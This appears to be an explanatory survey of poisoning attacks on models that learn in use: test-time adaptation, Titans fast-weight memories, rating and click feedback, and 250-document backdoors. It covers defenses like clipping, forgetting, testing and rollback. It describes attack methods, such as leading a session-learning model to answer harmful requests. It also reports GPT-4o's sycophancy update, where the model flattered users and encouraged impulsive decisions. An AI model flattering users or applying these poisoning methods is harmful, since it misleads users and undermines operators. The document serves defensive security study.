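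The older attacks are much less effective under these rules, and Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than people had believed. That seems right for CoTTA but not for TENT, since an operator facing their own attack would have done far better not to adapt the network. The result also depends on how much the operator gains from adapting. On ImageNet-C, the uncertainty attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, which was still below the 82.1% of the network without adaptation.

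Other researchers have since tried to make the attacks more practical. *R.I.P.* (2024) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's weights. The attacker resubmits images that the model has already misclassified. The paper claims that this is the first such attack that can realistically make a continually adapting model collapse.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify only images carrying a mark chosen by the attacker, while the overall mix of labels looks normal. Earlier targeted attacks also pulled similar images from honest users towards the attacker's chosen label, so an operator could notice that the label had become too common. Nguyen reports that the new attack withstands existing defenses.

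### Slower updates and safer averages

Su and colleagues added defenses one at a time to a method that simply minimises entropy, and measured the error rate under both of their attacks:

| Defenses in place | Confident poison | Uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also train for consistent answers on altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
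| Also average the weights over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The last row is close to the error rate without any attack. The filter is strict, because a network choosing between two of the ten classes must be about 98% sure before it learns from an image. Averaging limits the damage because each update moves the averaged model only 0.1% of the way towards the latest weights, but this also slows the model's response to genuine changes in the weather. Randomly restoring 1% of the weights to their original values at each step helped on its own but added nothing to the full combination.

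An attacker who prepared for these defenses might do better. According to *R.I.P.*, almost every modern method for continual adaptation applies random transformations to the images it trains on, and the attack exploits these transformations. Such transformations produce the altered copies in the third row.

Wu and colleagues protected the batch averages by mixing them with averages from training. If the training values have 60% of the weight, the average in the example above becomes 0.4 instead of 1, and the standard deviation about 2.9 instead of 4.5. They also used only training values in the network's last few layers. Together, these changes roughly halved the success rate of an attack with 20 images on ImageNet-C and barely reduced accuracy.

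Another protection is to replace the batch average with the median, as Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) do in *MedBN*. In the example, the median is only about 0.07. But *MedBN* still computes the spread by squaring each value's distance from the median, so ten extreme images can inflate it. The researchers also tried the median absolute deviation, the measure that ANTIDOTE used for network traffic. It gave a strong defense but substantially reduced accuracy.

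Cong and colleagues tried to protect TTT by altering the poisoned images, but JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours and random resizing all failed to stop the attack. Training the network on poisoned examples in advance stopped it but lowered the network's accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

### A memory made of weights

Most language models use attention, which compares each new token with all earlier ones in the text. This is accurate, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A model with fast weights instead compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The idea dates from the 1980s, according to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). The model's other weights, called slow weights, don't change while it processes the text.

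Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, made the memory a small machine-learning model inside the large one. Its weights $W$ take one training step for every token $x_t$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1};x_t)$$

The loss $\ell$ needs no human labels because the model derives the target from the text itself. Sun and colleagues call these layers test-time training layers. They learn what the text contains, whereas the image-rotation method, also called test-time training, adapts to new conditions.

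Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting. Their memory $M$ stores pairs of keys and values, where a key works somewhat like an address. For each token, the model does the following:

1. Slow weights turn the token into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$.
2. The memory predicts the value from the key. The loss is the squared error, $\ell = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$.
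3. The model calculates the gradient $g_t$ of this loss, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise. It is large when the new value differs greatly from the stored one.
4. It updates the memory:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

To read the memory, the model turns its current input into a query $q$ and computes $M(q)$ without changing any weights.

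In these formulas, $\theta_t$ is the step size. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over part of the previous update, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage. The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ runs from 0, which keeps everything, to 1, which erases the memory. The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token, as it learned to do during its original training. When $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ are zero, the formulas reduce to the rule for test-time training layers.

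### Overwriting one number

The smallest possible memory of this kind holds one number for one key. Suppose it stores $+1$, meaning "this sender is trustworthy", and an attacker repeatedly writes $-1$ under the same key. With a step size of 0.1 and no momentum or forgetting, each write changes the stored number to

$$M - 0.1 \times 2(M+1) = 0.8M - 0.2$$

After $m$ writes the number is $-1 + 2(0.8)^m$. It falls to 0.6, 0.28 and 0.02, and turns negative at the fourth write. The memory doesn't record how much evidence supported the original $+1$, so a fact learned from a thousand honest sentences is as easy to overwrite as one learned from a single sentence. The attacker's change is just as easy to undo, because one honest write of $+1$ then brings the number back above zero.

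Forgetting and momentum both speed up the attack:

| Attack writes | Plain memory | With forgetting ($\alpha = 0.1$) | With momentum ($\eta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.75 |

Forgetting weakens the original fact between writes, but it also weakens the attacker's version, which never gets below −0.67. If the attacker stops after two writes, the number is still slightly positive, but momentum carries the update over to the next token and moves the number down to −0.18, even if that token has nothing to do with this key. The model could prevent this by setting $\eta_t$ near zero when the subject changes, if it has learned to detect such changes.

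This type of memory may not need momentum. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses it for decision-making tasks, found only slightly lower peak performance without momentum and attributed the difference to one poorly trained run. But the comparison included very few runs.

To save time, Titans can process tokens in chunks and calculate every gradient from the memory's state at the start of the chunk. Four attack writes in one chunk then each subtract 0.4, so the number drops from 1 to −0.6. It would drop only to −0.18 if each gradient were calculated after the previous write.

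If honest text also keeps writing $+1$ under the key, the stored number settles at $1-2\nu$ on average, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the writes. An attacker with 5% of the writes lowers it only to 0.9, as long as the writes are well mixed. He can lower it much further if his text comes last, or if nobody else mentions the subject.

### Similar keys

A real memory holds many facts in the same weights, so changing one also changes others. In a memory that multiplies a key by a list of weights $w$ to get one number, a write under key $k$ moves $w$ in the direction of $k$. If all keys have length 1, as in Titans, the answer for another key $k'$ changes by $k\cdot k'$ times as much as the answer for $k$.

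The four writes above lower the answer for $k$ by 1.18. The answer for a key with a similarity of 0.9 to $k$ falls by 1.06, so if it also started at $+1$, it becomes slightly negative. With a similarity of 0.5, the answer drops from $+1$ to 0.41, and a key at right angles to $k$ keeps its old answer. An attacker who defames one sender may therefore damage the reputation of others with similar names or jobs.

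Titans can also use a memory with two or more layers. The effect of a write on other keys then depends on the memory's current weights, so it is much harder to predict.

A real attacker also can't write $-1$ directly, because he supplies text, which the slow weights turn into keys, values and step sizes. He would have to find sentences that the model stores strongly under the right key, which is easier if he has a copy of the model to experiment on.

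### Resetting the learned state

How far poison spreads depends on when the operator resets the learned state and on who shares it:

| Design | When the state resets | Who can write to it | Whose outputs it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages taken from the current batch | After each batch | Anyone with an image in the batch | Everyone in the batch |
| TENT, DUA, or TTT that keeps learning | When the operator restores an earlier model | Anyone who sends images | All later users |
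| TTT that restarts for each image | After each image | The sender | The sender |
| Test-time training layers and Titans | Normally before each new sequence | Anyone whose text enters the sequence | The user of that session |

Frequent resets are the simplest protection, but they erase what the model has learned. Cong and colleagues chose to attack the version of TTT that keeps learning because it performs much better than the version that resets.

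*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes fast weights as memory that belongs to one sequence. This makes them session state, so a user who writes nonsense harms only himself. But other people's text often enters a session too. If the model summarises a web page or an inbox, whoever wrote the page or the emails can write to its memory. The damage could also outlast the session if an operator saved the fast weights to help the model remember a user. If several users shared the saved memory, one could poison it for the others.

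### Research models and products

Cong and colleagues write that people already use test-time adaptation in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Their source for the cars is the paper that introduced DUA, so the claim is better evidence of what researchers hope to do than of what cars on the road already do.

Titans began as a research design, with models of up to 760 million parameters, which is small for a language model. The original paper came without code and left several design choices open, so *Titans Revisited* (2025) had to reconstruct the model to study it. Newer designs may be easier to adopt. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one that turns some of a language model's existing weights into fast weights, so developers don't have to add a separate memory.

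This work doesn't show that any public chatbot uses test-time training layers or Titans, but companies often keep the design of their models secret, so we can't rule it out. Fast weights also include simpler memories that take a similar correction step for each token, and we can infer little about how widely companies use those from whether they use Titans.

### The missing experiment on language models

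No well-established figures exist for how much hostile text it takes to corrupt a language model's fast weights. Results for image classifiers can't be used instead, because attacks on those classifiers mostly distort batch averages or exploit a network's uncertainty, whereas a Titans memory learns to match keys with values and normally starts afresh with each sequence.

Researchers have begun to study related security risks. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) and *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) concern language models that learn at test time. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) concerns a similar design, which also compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size.

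An experiment on fast weights would have to separate poisoning from the ordinary influence of text. Any language model that reads "the meeting is on Tuesday" may repeat it later, even if its weights never change. Researchers could let a model read hostile text, continue with harmless text until attention can no longer reach the hostile part, and then ask questions. They would repeat the test with a memory saved before the attack. If the model gave wrong answers only with the later memory, the fast weights would be the cause. Researchers could also vary the number of hostile sentences to check whether a real memory is corrupted as quickly as in the one-number example.

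## Which lessons carry over to neural models that learn in use

Until researchers measure how much hostile text it takes to corrupt fast weights, the older cases are the best guide to the danger. How well they apply depends mostly on who shares the learned changes. A coding assistant that its developer retrains on all users' clicks has shared state, like Gmail's filter. A Titans memory that resets for each sequence has session state, like a personal spam filter that its owner wipes after every use.

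| Lesson from older systems | Shared weights | Session memory |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker only needs to add data | Holds | Holds if his text gets into the victim's session |
| Forgetting helps the attacker | Holds if new data simply replaces old data | Partly reverses if forgetting restores the starting weights |
| A small share of the data does little damage | Holds for general damage, fails for hidden triggers | Untested |
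| Tests on trusted data catch bad updates | Holds for general damage, fails for targeted attacks | Too slow to run after every token |
| Restoring an old version removes the damage | Holds if the operator notices and has a clean version | Holds unless somebody saved the memory |

### Steering a shared model with ratings and clicks

Spammers poisoned webmail filters by clicking "not spam", and many chatbots have similar buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who can only send prompts and vote on the answers. This user can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and vote for the false one whenever it comes up.

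The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them from this user. In two-choice questions, the model then chose the false statement about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It gave the false answer only 16% of the time, even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples. The effect was stronger in code, where 200 poisoned examples were enough to put an insecure setting into 60% of the model's programs. The paper reports an effect of only 11% in two-choice questions for a second training method, although it calls the two methods comparable. Votes seem to strengthen a tendency the model already has more easily than they teach it a new fact.

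OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows that users' ratings can help steer a deployed model even without an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behavior, and that the ratings probably made the behavior worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

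Nobody had coordinated the ratings, and they were only one of several possible causes. The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary feedback can change a model for all its users, but we can't use it to estimate how many malicious ratings an attacker would need.

Corrupting a model may take little fake feedback if few users give any. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million messages produce about 1,000 reactions, and adding 53 fake ones would make 5% of the total fake. Honest reactions can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Users rarely give a refusal a "love" reaction, so the reward model that predicted their reactions sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

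Cursor, a code editor, learns from much more plentiful data. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions users accept, and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

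$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time.

Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10% of the time, while an attacker's accounts always accept it. If those accounts see a share $\nu$ of all its appearances, the acceptance rate is $0.1(1-\nu)+\nu$, which passes 25% when $\nu$ exceeds one sixth. Only requests that lead to this suggestion count toward that share, so the attacker doesn't need to fake a sixth of all 400 million requests, which would be hard. For a little-used software library, which is like a rare word in a spam filter, a few dozen fake requests a day might be enough.

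This calculation leaves out much of the real system. Cursor's reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, among other things, and the model has to make the insecure suggestion before anyone can accept it. Jain doesn't report any attacks.

### Getting into somebody else's session

If learned changes stay within one session, an attacker who wants to affect other users has to get his text into their sessions, for example through a document or an email that they ask the model to summarise. But confining changes to a session doesn't protect the operator from the user. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* tested four fairly small language models that adjusted added weights after every message and discarded them at the end of the session. Simulated users tried to lead each model, step by step, to answer a request that it should refuse. On average, they succeeded 47% of the time when the models learned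 from the messages, compared with 34% when the weights stayed fixed.

Most of this difference disappeared when the models answered the same messages but learned from harmless or unrelated text, which is strong evidence that the learning itself caused it. The effect was mostly limited to the request the session had been leading up to, and an adapted model was only slightly more willing to answer other harmful requests.

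### How far a forgetting memory can move

In a centroid detector, honest traffic limits the attacker by pulling the centre back. Forgetting can have the same effect in a neural memory, even if the attacker writes every token. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the weights after $t$ updates and the starting weights. Each update removes a fraction $\alpha$ of this difference and then takes a step of size $\eta$ along a gradient $g_t$, whose length is at most $G$:

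$$d_t = (1-\alpha)\,d_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

No step can add more than $\eta G$ to the total displacement, so

$$\|d_t\| \le (1-\alpha)\,\|d_{t-1}\| + \eta G$$

The memory starts with $d_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $t$ times gives a geometric series:

$$\|d_t\| \le \eta G\,\big(1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{t-1}\big) = \eta G\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha} \le \frac{\eta G}{\alpha}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $G = 1$, an attacker can move the weights by at most 10 if $\alpha = 0.001$, and by at most 0.1 if $\alpha = 0.1$. Without forgetting, there is no limit, and 10,000 updates in the same direction could move the weights by 100.

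This partly reverses the lesson from the centroid detector, which was easier to move when it forgot quickly. The detector replaced old honest data with whatever arrived next, while this memory returns to starting weights that the developer chose. Strong forgetting protects those starting weights but not the facts that the memory picked up earlier in the session, so a designer who wants a long memory has to accept a looser limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, less than 0.003% of what the memory has learned remains after another 100 updates, compared with about 90% when $\alpha = 0.001$.

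Real memories may not satisfy the assumptions. The forgetting rule in Titans shrinks the weights towards zero, which returns them to their starting values only if they started at zero. With momentum, where each step carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous one, the limit rises to $\eta G/\big(\alpha(1-m)\big)$, which is ten times larger for $m = 0.9$. A squared-error loss also has no fixed $G$ unless the designer clips the gradients, which means shortening any gradient above a set length.

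### Small changes in weights, large changes in behavior

Even a tight limit on how much the weights can change doesn't guarantee that the model will behave much as before. Suppose an assistant follows instructions from senders whose trust score is above zero, and one sender scores −0.05. If raising one weight by 0.1 raises that score by 0.1, the score becomes 0.05 and the assistant starts following that sender's instructions. In a memory with several layers, later layers can also amplify a change in an earlier one.

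To turn the limit on how far the weights move into a guarantee about behavior, a designer would need a number $L$ such that moving the weights by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. The output could then change by at most $L\eta G/\alpha$. For a large network, any $L$ that researchers can prove is likely to be too large to be useful. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* shows that the problem arises in practice, since a few updates on the user's plain prompt alone made several smaller language models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

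The limit also weakens if the amount of forgetting depends on the input, as it does in Titans. An attacker with a copy of the model could look for text that makes the model forget less. If the text lowers $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001, then 1,000 tokens can move the weights by 6.3 instead of 0.1. If it lowers $\alpha$ to zero, the limit disappears.

The designer could set a minimum $\alpha$ that no input can override, but this would also limit how long the model remembers honest text. The size of each update would need a maximum that no input can override. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, text that the model predicted poorly got more weight in training, so users had some influence over how much the model learned from them.

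### When a few hundred documents are enough

The centroid detector was safe from an attacker with a small share of the traffic. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on language models for which the attacker's share of the training data hardly matters. Language models had seemed to be protected much as the detector was, because even 0.1% of a large model's training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

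The attack used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. If the attack works, the model writes gibberish after the trigger but otherwise behaves normally.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half as much and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

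Inserting 100 documents never produced a working backdoor, but 250 did so reliably at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had read over 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked.

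A plausible explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poison. The attacker writes almost every document that contains the trigger, even though those documents are a tiny share of the dataset. Rare words in SpamBayes were easy to poison for the same reason.

Hillel and colleagues suggest much the same for user votes. They think honest feedback on other subjects pushes the weights in mostly unrelated directions, so it doesn't cancel the attacker's influence. In their test with false stock-market news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples.

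An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still needs a larger share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted fraction, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does less and less general damage as the dataset grows. We need to know what the attacker wants before deciding whether his share or his number of documents matters more.

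### Why this doesn't settle the case of fast weights

Souly and colleagues' experiments leave some questions open even for ordinary training. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also stresses that writing gibberish is simple, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The result makes more harmful backdoors plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

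Updates during inference differ in more basic ways from pretraining, where all documents change the same weights and their effects add up over the whole run. If a memory resets before each sequence, 250 documents in 250 different sessions have no combined effect. Together, the documents come to 420,000 tokens, the length of several novels, which would be very long for a single session.

Fast weights, however, may need much less poison, because they are designed to change quickly. The one-number memory in the earlier example changed sign after four writes. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned documents in total when many arrived in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text for the attack to work. If so, a memory that updates at every token could go through all those updates within a page or two, but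 nobody has tested this.

The wider literature on language models doesn't fill the gap. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define poisoning as an attack on training or fine-tuning, so their review doesn't cover learning during inference.

The 250-document result applies more directly to the slow weights of such a model, which come from ordinary training. As *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* explains, the slow weights learn how to construct the memory's updates and how to use what it stores. An attacker who planted a backdoor in them might therefore be able to, for example, make a trigger phrase switch off forgetting. This is speculation, but it suggests that checking only the text in a session may not be enough.

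### Testing updates before accepting them

Testing each update on trusted data is practical when updates are hours apart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code, as often as every five hours. Before each release, the company tests the new version for significant regressions. This isn't practical for a memory that changes with every token, because asking even 50 short test questions after each token would take far more computation than reading the text. The operator could test only occasionally, perhaps before saving a memory for later.

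Targeted attacks can pass these tests. The backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger, and the models in Hillel and colleagues' study did about as well as before on a general knowledge test. Focused spam got past Reject On Negative Impact in the same way.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* found the same weakness in a detector for session learning. The detector checks whether the updates have made a fixed set of harmful answers more likely. When it compared each model's final weights with its starting weights, it flagged none of 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. When it checked every update separately, it flagged 80% of the attack sessions, but also 81% of the harmless ones.

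OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update because none of its release tests measured it. The update did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial was unlikely to expose the flattery, because such trials rely partly on the same ratings that may have encouraged it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

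A test can also miss slow drift if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose the operator allows a new version to score up to 0.5% lower than the last. With a release every five hours, or about 34 a week, the score could fall by more than 15% in a week without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the same older version would prevent this.

Monitoring simple statistics also helps. Cursor's reward didn't penalise Composer for code it didn't write, so during training the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Monitoring the same statistic could also reveal an attacker, though none was involved in this case.

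### Clipping and robust averages

Robust averages like those in ANTIDOTE limit the influence of extreme data as long as most contributions are honest. A company that retrains on many users' ratings could average each user's ratings and then take the median across users. But a single session may have no honest majority, because a long document from an attacker can supply most of the text.

Clipping gradients doesn't require an honest majority and takes little computation. It limits how much each update can change the model, but an attacker can make up for this by sending more updates, so clipping slows drift without stopping it. It may have no effect on a backdoor that builds up through many updates of ordinary size.

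Clipping also removes some useful information, because rare but correct facts can cause large gradients too. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically. Raising the clipping level $\tau$ preserves more honest information, so the error from clipping shrinks in proportion to $\tau^{-\beta}$. It also lets in more poison, whose effect grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. Balancing the two gives

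$$\tau \propto \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}, \qquad \text{extra loss} \propto \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

If $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the extra loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the fraction of data that is poisoned. In a smooth problem with no rare, extreme data, it would grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is a hundred times smaller than $\varepsilon$ at 1% poison. A system that has to learn from rare examples is therefore hard to protect by clipping alone.

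### Making accounts expensive

An operator can charge for accounts or cap how much each one contributes. How well this works depends on whether the attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. Suppose a company collects 10 million ratings and uses at most ten from each account. An attacker who needs 1% of the ratings needs about 10,000 accounts. If he needs only 100 ratings, ten accounts are enough, no matter how many ratings the company collects.

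Account limits therefore work better against general damage than against targeted attacks. They make slow poisoning more expensive if the attacker has to keep buying new accounts, but they can't stop the kind of drift seen in GPT-4o, where honest users supplied the ratings. They also can't stop someone from poisoning a web page, which doesn't require an account.

### Waiting before learning

A delay between collecting data and learning from it gives the operator time to look for coordinated accounts and remove suspicious examples. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* ran an existing safety filter on each message. The filter flagged all 100 attack sessions before the final request, on average after six or seven of the twelve messages. An operator could use such a filter to keep unsafe messages out of the training data. But it detects dangerous requests, so it would probably miss a false claim about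 a product or an email sender.

A system like Cursor's can't easily hold data back before training on it, because its training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model and the data becomes less suitable after each update. With a new version every two hours, data held for a day would be twelve versions old. The company has been trying to shorten this cycle, which would leave less time to check the data.

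The operator can't delay updates to fast weights, because the model needs the memory for the next token. But the operator can let the memory change immediately within a session and wait before saving it or sharing it with other users. This keeps most of the benefit while limiting the immediate damage to one session. Waiting helps against slow drift only if the operator uses the time to compare the data or the model with older versions.

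### Restoring an earlier version

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old version solved the problem because the bad behavior had appeared suddenly and OpenAI knew which update to undo. After a slow attack, it may be unclear which saved version is still clean, and restoring a very old one loses months of legitimate learning. If an attack is targeted, the operator may see no reason to restore anything, since only the victim sees the effect.

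Restoring the weights also doesn't remove the false ratings from the training data, so the next round of training can bring the damage back. An operator that releases new versions every few hours would therefore have to pause learning until it has found and removed the bad data.

Session memory is much easier to restore, because a reset removes everything the model learned in the session and takes almost no effort. If users keep saved memories, the operator needs a separate history for each user, and restoring an earlier copy may erase things the user wanted the model to remember. A reset also can't undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email.

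### Output filters can fail either way

An operator can also check each answer before anyone sees it, but a failure of this filter doesn't show that the model has learned anything bad. Tay's echo function could have published offensive text on command even if Microsoft had switched off all learning. A model's built-in refusals can also fail without any learning. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, attacks on language models succeeded 34% of the time with fixed weights and 47% of the time with updates, so learning accounted for only a little over a quarter of the 47%.

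Learning makes filtering harder. Developers test a filter on the kinds of answers a model gives at launch, but the model may later give different ones. They can retrain the filter on new examples, but attackers can then poison the filter too, as the subtitle of *Rapid Poison* (2026), *Practical Poisoning Attacks Against the Rapid Response Framework*, indicates.

Some poisoned answers also look acceptable. A false headline about the stock market contains no forbidden words, and code with an insecure setting still runs. The flattery in GPT-4o's answers was a problem mainly because there was so much of it, and a filter that judges one answer at a time can't detect that. The operator is more likely to notice such changes by comparing the model's answers with an older version's answers to the same questions.
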